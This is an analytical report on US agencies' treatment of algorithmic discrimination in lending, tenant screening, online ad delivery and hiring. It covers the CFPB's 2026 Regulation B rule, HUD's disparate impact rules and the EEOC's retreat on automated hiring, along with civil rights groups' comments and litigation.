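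The Bureau replied that the Court had barely explained its reading of section 805(a) and had cited only a 1979 case in which a neighbouring clause referred to effects. It added that section 805 exempts certain conduct by property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute has no such clause or exemption. This is a real difference, but Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote section 805. A court that agreed with the CFPB would have to explain why such similar words create liability for effects under one statute but not the other, sometimes for the same mortgage.

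A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's view, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). However, the Act protects lenders that follow a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down, so a borrower who wins the argument in a few years may collect nothing for what lenders do now.

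The CFPB also shared the concern in Trump's 2025 order that fear of liability pushes businesses to take race into account. Opponents replied that the Bureau had given no examples, and that credit is not limited to a fixed number of applicants. An employer with 70 jobs must reject one applicant to hire another, whereas a lender can often approve more people without refusing others. This second argument is good for most consumer credit, but weaker for a lender with a fixed sum to lend.

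### What the lending studies found

The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU cited a finding that lenders in 2019 were 80% more likely to deny home loans to Black applicants than to white applicants "with similar financial backgrounds". The finding comes from Martinez and Kirchner (2021), who analysed more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans for the news outlet The Markup. They adjusted for 17 factors, including income, debt and loan size.

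The 80% figure is relative and can sound larger than it is. The two groups also cited unadjusted denial rates on purchase loans of about 15% for Black families and 5% for white families. Raising 5% by 80% gives 9%, a gap of four points. The figures come from different data, but they suggest that the adjustments explain more than half of the original ten-point gap.

The Markup's analysis did not include credit scores, because the CFPB removes them from the public data to protect applicants' privacy. Banking trade groups objected to this omission, and it matters because lenders rely heavily on credit scores and Black applicants have lower scores on average. "Similar financial backgrounds" is therefore too strong a description of the applicants compared.

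Later research with better data found a smaller unexplained gap. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records that included credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting software, which does not take race into account. Observable risk factors explained most of the difference in denials and left a gap of one to two percentage points, at least some of which was explained by risk factors missing from the data.

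In its July 2026 comment to the FTC, the Lawyers' Committee cited *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2019), a study of algorithmic lending that examined interest rates on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These government-sponsored companies absorb the loss when a borrower defaults, and they charge the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio therefore present the lender with the same credit risk, so credit risk does not explain a difference in their rates.

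Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on purchase loans, or about $240 a year on a loan of $300,000. The gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that used algorithms than at face-to-face lenders. But in the version of the study published in a journal in 2022, the algorithmic lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on government-insured loans. In a sample of government-insured loans, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found that differences in upfront payments offset the gaps in interest rates.

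This research gives only limited support to the claim that lenders often treat equally qualified applicants differently, and more support to the effects test. If most of the gap in denials comes from credit scores and debt, a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination will do little to reduce it. A lender can usually justify using credit scores because they predict default, so the test matters most when another model, perhaps one that adds bank account records, predicts default equally well with a smaller gap. The 2021 memo asked regulators to look for such models.

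### How platforms choose who sees an advertisement

In ad targeting, an advertiser on a social media platform chooses who may see an ad, such as everyone over 25 in Ohio. In the next step, ad delivery, the platform predicts which of those people are likely to respond and runs an automated auction for each ad space on their screens, so most of the permitted audience may never see the ad.

Ali and colleagues (2019), cited in the 2021 memo, placed job ads on Facebook with identical targeting to test how far these predictions skew an audience. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed lumber industry jobs to an audience that was 90% male and supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female.

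Early complaints against Facebook focused on targeting because advertisers could exclude groups from seeing ads for jobs, housing or credit. In March 2019, Facebook settled with the ACLU and other groups and agreed to stop advertisers in these areas from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. In September 2019, the ACLU announced that the EEOC had found reasonable cause to believe that several employers had broken the law with ads targeted in these ways. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU reversed this order in their 2025 comment, writing that the EEOC's finding led to the settlement.

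The Justice Department's June 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, also covered ad delivery. Meta agreed to build a system to bring the mix of people who saw housing ads closer, by sex and estimated race, to the mix of people eligible to see them. It said it would extend the system to job and credit ads. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, less than four weeks before the new Regulation B.

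### A loan advertisement that some people never see

Regulation B barred lenders from making "any oral or written statement" that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. Since 1985 the official commentary had extended this to "acts or practices". Regulators used the rule against redlining, for example when a bank advertised and opened branches only in white neighbourhoods. They reasoned that encouraging one group could discourage another.

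The new rule covers only words and images. A statement violates it only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The Bureau added that encouraging one group "cannot discourage" people who were not the intended recipients.

Suppose a lender advertises "Home loans at low rates. Apply today" and uses a targeting tool to keep Black users from seeing the ad. Regulators could have called the exclusion a discouraging practice under the old rule. The new rule doesn't cover it, because the ad's words are harmless, the choice of audience is not a statement, and the excluded users were not the intended recipients. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU made this their main argument about online advertising, and they read the new text correctly.

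Their claim that the lender "inherently discourages" people who never see the ad is less convincing. The CFPB answered that such people may be "entirely unaware" of it, and it is odd to say that an unseen message discouraged anyone. The groups could have argued instead that the lender had evaded the Act by keeping people from becoming applicants. The Act expressly lets the CFPB write rules to prevent evasion, so it could have banned this kind of targeting without calling it discouragement.

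A disparate treatment claim is also difficult, even though the exclusion is intentional, because the Act protects an "applicant", defined as someone who applies to a creditor, and people who never saw the ad may never apply. The CFPB recognised this problem when it defended what remained of the discouragement rule. It wrote that without such a rule, a lender could post a sign offering credit only to people under 65, "arguably without violating" the Act with respect to those who stayed away.

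*CFPB v. Townstone Financial* provides a counterargument. The CFPB sued a Chicago mortgage lender whose radio hosts had disparaged Black neighbourhoods, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Act allows regulators to protect prospective applicants. But the case concerned remarks people could hear, and the court upheld a rule that the CFPB has since narrowed. A claim based on the statute alone would be much harder to win.

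Other laws cover part of the gap:

| What happens | Old Regulation B | New Regulation B | Other federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender hides a mortgage ad from Black users | Discouragement claim through "acts or practices" | No discouragement claim; disparate treatment doubtful unless someone applies | Fair Housing Act, which protects "any person" |
| A lender hides a credit card ad from women | The same | The same | None that clearly applies |
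| A lender targets a whole region, but the platform shows a mortgage ad mostly to white men | Uncertain, since the lender did not choose the result | No discouragement claim | Perhaps disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act |

A plaintiff alleging race discrimination might also use section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute that guarantees an equal right to make contracts. It requires proof of intent, does not cover sex, and usually protects only people who tried to make a contract. Women excluded from ads for credit cards or car loans therefore depend mainly on state law. The Lawyers' Committee filed a supporting brief in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), in which a California appeals court let a woman sue over insurance ads that Facebook had allegedly withheld from her because of her age and sex.

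### The final rule and the lawsuits

The CFPB published the final rule on 22 April 2026 as Federal Register document 2026-07804. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and cited that number as proof that a comment period of about a month was long enough.

On algorithms, the Bureau answered that a lender still may not adopt a neutral policy as a proxy for race or sex. That prohibition does not cover a lender whose model finds such a proxy on its own. The Bureau added that liability for a policy's effects might burden AI developers and make it harder to use their models to expand credit. In any case, it considered the law's limit to intentional discrimination "a choice of Congress".

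The CFPB accepted that targeted digital advertising "may present new risks for consumers" but said that the "knows or should know" standard was enough to deal with them. That standard does not answer the objection about hidden ads, because it applies only to statements. Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau conceded that lenders might exclude some groups from advertising campaigns, leaving them unaware of some credit products. It expected that lenders' freedom to direct encouraging ads at any group would offset some of this harm.

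Industry commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to test their policies, since the Fair Housing Act and state laws still impose liability for discriminatory effects. The Bureau declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. It did not forbid the tests, but cautious lenders may do fewer of them, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2021 memo requested.

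The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the complaint alleges that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the Bureau analysed costs and benefits inadequately, and that it skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses. It also challenges the acting director's authority to hold the post. The Lawyers' Committee is not among the counsel NCLC lists.

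If the court rules for the Alliance only on procedural grounds, the Bureau can repeat the process and issue the same rule. A ruling that the Act itself includes an effects test would prevent that, unless a higher court reversed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading.

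The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so its suit did not block the 21 July effective date. The National Urban League's separate suit on 29 October suggests that the rule was still in place then, and no court appears to have ruled on its validity by early December 2026.

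## HUD and the EEOC: tenant screening and automated hiring

A landlord who wants to check a rental applicant usually buys a report from a tenant screening company. The company takes the applicant's name, date of birth and sometimes Social Security number, searches credit files, eviction cases and criminal records for matches, and sends back what it finds. Many companies also reduce the records to a score or a recommendation to accept or decline.

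Errors often occur when a screening company matches records to people. Court files rarely include Social Security numbers, so a company that matches by name alone can give an applicant someone else's conviction. This is more likely to happen to Latino, Asian and Black applicants because surnames in these groups are less varied. Even a correct match can mislead if the company copied the court data before a judge dismissed or sealed the case.

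Racial gaps can appear even when every record is accurate. In the July 2021 housing memo, Upturn and its co-signers pointed out that American landlords file about three million eviction cases a year. Few end in a judgment for the landlord at trial, and many end in dismissal or an agreement that lets the tenant stay. In Washington, D.C., twenty landlords filed nearly half of all eviction cases in 2018, often suing the same tenants repeatedly. A score that counts filings therefore partly measures how readily a tenant's last landlord sued.

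In their February 2026 comment to HUD, PRRAC, the Lawyers' Committee and its Washington affiliate cited research showing that Black people make up 18.6% of renters but 43% of those evicted. White people make up 50.4% of renters and 32% of those evicted. Dividing one rate by the other gives the relative risk:

$$\frac{43/18.6}{32/50.4} \approx 3.6$$

Black renters were about 3.6 times as likely to be evicted. This doesn't show that any landlord discriminated, since Black renters have lower incomes on average. But almost any score that uses eviction records will affect Black renters disproportionately, so the legal argument will be about whether the score is justified and whether there are alternatives. A company can defend counting unpaid judgments much more easily than counting dismissed cases.

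The best-known legal challenge to such a score is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, which renters filed in Massachusetts in 2022. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and years of good references, received a score of 324 and a recommendation to decline. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent while ignoring vouchers, through which a public agency pays landlords much of the rent directly. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average, so this choice of factors hurt them more.

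SafeRent replied that it did not make housing decisions, but in 2023 the judge let the Fair Housing Act claim against it proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024, without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent body validated the score. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The Lawyers' Committee did not represent the renters.

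### The July 2021 memo on housing

The Lawyers' Committee was one of seven organisations that signed the housing memo, and the contact person was at Upturn. The signatories wanted HUD to develop tests for discrimination in digital systems and to open cases itself, because renters rarely learn enough about a score to complain. They asked it to recommend that housing providers audit their models, adopt less discriminatory alternatives and publish the audits. They also wanted HUD to make clear that platforms could be liable for skewed delivery of housing ads.

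HUD had warned landlords in 2016 that they could not justify rejecting everyone with a criminal record. The signatories wanted similar guidance on eviction records and credit reports that would require landlords to show that a screening rule was necessary and narrowly tailored. They pointed to local laws that bar landlords from rejecting applicants over eviction cases that an earlier landlord did not win at trial.

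Their requests to the FTC and the CFPB concerned accuracy. They asked both agencies to warn screening companies that practices such as matching records by name alone, reporting sealed records and reporting court cases without their outcomes violate the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They wanted the FTC to use its power to compel companies to explain how they build reports and scores, and they wanted the Justice Department to investigate and sue.

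The accuracy requests had the most success, at least for a while. The CFPB issued an opinion against name-only matching in November 2021 and another on sealed records and missing outcomes in January 2024. In October 2023 TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million to settle FTC and CFPB charges over its tenant screening reports. It is hard to tell how much the memo contributed, because consumer lawyers had complained about these errors for years. The CFPB withdrew both opinions in May 2025, but the statute still requires accuracy and renters can still sue under it.

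HUD issued guidance on tenant screening and online housing ads in 2024, covering much of what the memo had requested. In 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew its guidance on criminal records.

### HUD's rule and the defences for algorithms

Such guidance explains how HUD reads the law on discriminatory effects. HUD set out the standard itself, a burden-shifting test, in a February 2013 regulation. At the third step, a renter had to show that another practice "could" serve the landlord's interests with a less discriminatory effect. HUD refused to require that the alternative be "equally effective", saying many housing practices are hard to quantify.

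A screening score that leaves out dismissed eviction cases might predict missed rent slightly less well than one that includes them. The 2013 wording allowed a renter to argue that this was good enough. But HUD's reason for the wording is weaker for screening scores, because a company can measure how well a score predicts.

In August 2019 HUD proposed a much stricter rule with three special defences for models. A landlord who proved any one of them could defeat a renter's claim at the first step, before the renter had seen the model.

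| Defence | What the landlord would show | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model predicts a valid objective, and no important input is a close proxy for a protected characteristic | Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one |
| Outside developer | A recognised third party makes the model, and the landlord uses it as intended | Many landlords buy their models, so the defence would cover most of them |
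| Outside validation | A neutral expert finds the model accurate and free of close proxies | An accurate model may still have a less discriminatory alternative |

The objections come from *Reconsideration of HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2019), a comment by the Center for Democracy & Technology, Upturn and other digital rights groups and academics. The comment gives the example of surnames and ZIP codes, which are each weak indicators of race but together a much stronger one. It also cites a 2007 Federal Reserve study of credit scoring, which found that the inputs did not act as proxies for race but that average scores differed substantially between racial groups, a gap that checking the inputs alone would have missed.

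Banking groups supported the proposal because, according to the National Law Review, they thought it reflected the limits on liability in *Inclusive Communities* and gave businesses necessary guidance. HUD justified the outside developer defence by arguing that renters could sue the company that made the model and so fix the problem for every landlord using it. This argument was reasonable, but in 2019 it was far from certain that the Fair Housing Act covered such companies, and SafeRent contested this point a few years later.

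The Lawyers' Committee filed its own comment on 18 October 2019. It objected, among other things, that renters would have to rebut a landlord's reasons for a policy when they were badly placed to know them. Four local groups, including its Washington and Chicago affiliates, filed a separate comment, the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2019). The Lawyers' Committee did not sign the digital rights groups' comment or Americans for Financial Reform's *Joint Letter to HUD Opposing Disparate Impact Rollback* (2019), in which 45 organisations warned that companies would "hide behind the formulas".

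HUD's final rule of September 2020 replaced the three defences with one for predictive models. A landlord could escape liability if the outcome the model predicted did not have a disparate impact on the protected group compared with "similarly situated individuals" outside it. The renter could rebut this defence by showing that a less discriminatory policy would produce the same outcome without materially greater costs. New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* (2020) describes the rule as removing the disparate impact test from most cases about algorithms, which is an exaggeration because the rule allowed this rebuttal.

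HUD explained the defence with an example from lending. If a lender were too strict with Black applicants, the Black borrowers it approved should default less often than white borrowers. If those borrowers defaulted at least as often, the lender could argue that its model was not too strict.

This reasoning can fail badly. Suppose a landlord accepts anyone whose predicted chance of missing rent is 10% or less. Of 100 white applicants, 80 have a true chance of 2% and 20 have a true chance of 8%, and the model accepts them all. Of 100 Black applicants, 30 have a chance of 2%, 30 have 6% and 40 have 8%, but the model wrongly puts the last group at 12% and rejects them. The average risks of the accepted tenants are:

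$$\text{White: } \frac{80 \times 2 + 20 \times 8}{100} = 3.2\% \qquad \text{Black: } \frac{30 \times 2 + 30 \times 6}{60} = 4\%$$

The model rejected 40 Black applicants who were no riskier than 20 white applicants it accepted. On HUD's reasoning, it was still not too strict with Black applicants, because the Black tenants it accepted miss rent more often on average than the white tenants. But those averages mostly reflect tenants who were not close to the cut-off. A court could avoid this mistake by comparing people with the same true risk, which HUD's own example did not do.

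On 22 October 2020 the Lawyers' Committee sued HUD in Connecticut on behalf of two fair housing organisations. The Lawyers' Committee's *Civil Rights Groups File Lawsuit Against Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2020) lists its co-counsel as the ACLU and its Connecticut affiliate, PRRAC and the law firm Cohen Milstein. Open Communities Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2020) argued that HUD had no power to add exemptions to the Act, and that the new defence differed so much from the proposed ones that the public never had a chance to comment on it. The second argument was strong because an agency's final rule must follow logically from its proposal.

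A Massachusetts judge blocked the rule three days later in a different case, one day before it was due to take effect. He found that the rule's "perplexing defenses" made the law less clear, according to the ACLU's *Reinstatement of HUD's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2021). The Connecticut court then paused the Lawyers' Committee's case while HUD reviewed the rule. HUD restored the 2013 text in March 2023.

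### The 2026 proposal and the joint comment

In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting the regulation without replacing it. It argued that courts should define the standard, especially since *Loper Bright* ended their deference to agencies. It also said the regulation no longer reflected current case law, and cited Trump's 2025 order against disparate impact liability. Yet HUD said the deletion would not "affect any rights or obligations".

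PRRAC, the Lawyers' Committee and its Washington affiliate disputed this last claim in their joint comment of 13 February. They argued that HUD could not cite a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as a reason for the deletion and also say that the deletion changed nothing. They also wrote that HUD had identified no new facts and had not explained what was legally wrong with the 2013 standard.

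The commenters' strongest argument is that HUD needs a discriminatory-effects standard for its own work. The Fair Housing Act requires HUD to accept complaints, investigate them and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe discrimination occurred. Under *Inclusive Communities*, some of these complaints will concern discriminatory effects, so HUD needs a standard for judging them whether or not it publishes one. It must also assess whether the cities, states and housing authorities it funds comply with civil rights law. According to the commenters, HUD didn't state in the notice which standard it would use. HUD could reply that its staff will apply the case law, but leaving the standard to the courts doesn't tell investigators how to judge the complaints they receive.

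The objection to the 30-day comment period is weaker. HUD justified the short period by citing the many comments on its earlier rules. The groups answered that none of those rules had proposed deleting the standard altogether, and that small organisations need time to learn of a proposal and respond. Their argument is sensible, but the Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum period and courts have often accepted 30 days.

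The groups offered *Kniaz v. Kay Management* as an example of what the standard can achieve. Tenants in Virginia had asked to move to a larger apartment in their complex. The manager ran a background check, found a felony conviction more than ten years old, and made them leave the apartment where they had lived for years without incident. The Lawyers' Committee and its Washington affiliate sued in 2019, alleging that automatically excluding anyone with a felony conviction disproportionately kept out Black renters, that the policy had no business justification, and that less discriminatory alternatives existed. In a partial consent judgment in 2020, the company agreed that the policy, which it had already repealed, violated the Act. The court barred it from enforcing the policy again.

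*Kniaz* shows how the three steps help lawyers build a case, but it shows less about what would happen without the regulation. The parties agreed on the result, so the case set no precedent, and private plaintiffs could bring the same suit today under *Inclusive Communities*. The groups themselves counted only two appeals court decisions that arguably departed from the usual test. Deleting the regulation would probably do more harm to renters who cannot find a lawyer and so rely on HUD's free complaint process.

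The comment does not discuss algorithms, but it seems relevant to screening software because it defends the standard a renter would use to challenge a score. The *Kniaz* tenants used the same standard to challenge a written policy. Kay Management's rule was also simple enough for a computer to apply. It is unclear whether HUD had finalized the deletion by early December 2026.

### Where hiring software acts

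Employers use software at several stages of hiring, starting before anyone applies. Advertising platforms influence who sees a vacancy, and recruitment sites search profiles and suggest candidates. Other programs then rank résumés, score personality tests and games, or analyse recorded video interviews. Upturn's *The Future of Work* notes that predictions based on past hiring can repeat old inequities at each stage, even when developers remove race, sex and age from the data.

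Amazon trained an experimental résumé tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Video and personality assessments can penalise speech patterns or traits associated with a disability that has no bearing on the job.

### The July 2021 memo on hiring

The ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination* (2021) went to the EEOC, the Labor Department, its contractor compliance office and the Justice Department. The Lawyers' Committee was one of eight signatories, and the contact was again at Upturn. The signatories noted that, as of January 2021, the EEOC had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology. They thought this was more because applicants didn't know about the software than because it didn't discriminate.

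They therefore wanted the EEOC to look for problems itself. It could use its power under Title VII to conduct and publish technical studies, and individual commissioners could file charges without waiting for a worker to complain. They also asked for guidance encouraging employers and vendors to audit their tools, and for records of when employers offered or refused accommodations to disabled applicants. The contractor compliance office, which audited thousands of federal contractors, could ask each one what selection software it used.

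The signatories' longer-term request was a rewrite of the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. The guidelines do not cover disability or age, and the signatories feared that an employer could use them to defend a tool by showing only a correlation with job performance. In 2018, an employment lawyer told the news site Quartz about a résumé tool whose best predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Such a pattern may hold in a company's past data without having anything to do with the work.

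Another request concerns who counts as an applicant, which could change the result of a case. Under the contractor compliance office's rule, a person generally had to express interest in a job to count. Suppose recruitment software assesses 1,000 white and 1,000 Black workers in a database and invites 200 of the white workers and 100 of the Black workers to apply. All 300 apply, and the employer hires 20 of the white applicants and 10 of the Black applicants.

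| Who counts | White hiring rate | Black hiring rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who applied | 20/200 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% | 1.0 |
| Everyone the software assessed | 20/1,000 = 2% | 10/1,000 = 1% | 0.5 |

The first calculation shows none of the disparity because the software created it before anyone applied. The signatories wanted the EEOC to adopt the rule and have it cover everyone whom hiring technology screens. They also wanted it to count disabled people who gave up because they could not use an online form. This would make records more complete, but employers could object that many people in a database would never have wanted the job.

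### What the EEOC adopted and later dropped

In October 2021, EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows launched an initiative on AI in hiring, warning that the technology could become "a high-tech pathway to discrimination" (EEOC, 2021). The agency published advice on disability law in May 2022 and on Title VII in May 2023. The Title VII advice explained that the law applies to algorithmic tools and that employers should check them for adverse impact (ACLU, 2023).

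The EEOC then made automated hiring an enforcement priority. Its plan for 2024 to 2028, adopted in September 2023, covers software that targets job ads, recruits applicants or helps make hiring decisions, whether it is used to exclude protected groups intentionally or has an adverse impact on them. The plan also covers online application systems that disabled people cannot easily use.

In its first case about automated hiring, the EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant discovered this by applying again with a later birth date and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The case showed that the EEOC would pursue employers over software, but it was a simple disparate treatment case and did not test how the law applies to a model that learns a harmful pattern from data.

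In Upturn's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*, six organisations asked Burrows in January 2024 to go further. They repeated the 2021 requests for studies and commissioner charges, and asked the EEOC to explain when software vendors are themselves liable. They argued that a site that matches workers to jobs is an employment agency under Title VII. A federal judge in California rejected a similar argument in *Mobley v. Workday* that July, but let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screens applicants, acted as the employers' agent.

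The Lawyers' Committee did not sign this letter. Its list of advocacy work (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) includes the 2021 hiring memo but no comment on the EEOC's draft enforcement plan. In October 2019, it helped convene about 50 specialists to discuss fairness in hiring algorithms. Its documented record on algorithms is therefore less extensive at the EEOC than at the FTC, where it led coalition filings in 2021 and 2026.

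The 2024 letter also urged the EEOC to turn its advice into formal guidance, approved by a vote of the commissioners, so that courts would give it more weight. A vote would also have made the advice harder to remove. In January 2025, days after Trump took office, the EEOC took its AI documents off its website, which did not require a vote. Trump also revoked the 1965 order that let the Labor Department audit contractors for race and sex discrimination, which removed most of the basis for the audits the memo was meant to expand.

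The enforcement plan was harder to change because that required a vote. Trump had removed two commissioners, including Burrows, and the EEOC lacked a quorum until October 2025. But the agency could stop pursuing disparate impact cases without changing the plan. In September 2025, it told staff they had until the end of the month to close any charge based only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo that the Associated Press obtained.

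Workers whose charges the EEOC closes can still sue, but they must find their own lawyer and statistical expert. They also lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins. An applicant who suspects that software rejected them may therefore have too little evidence to start a case.
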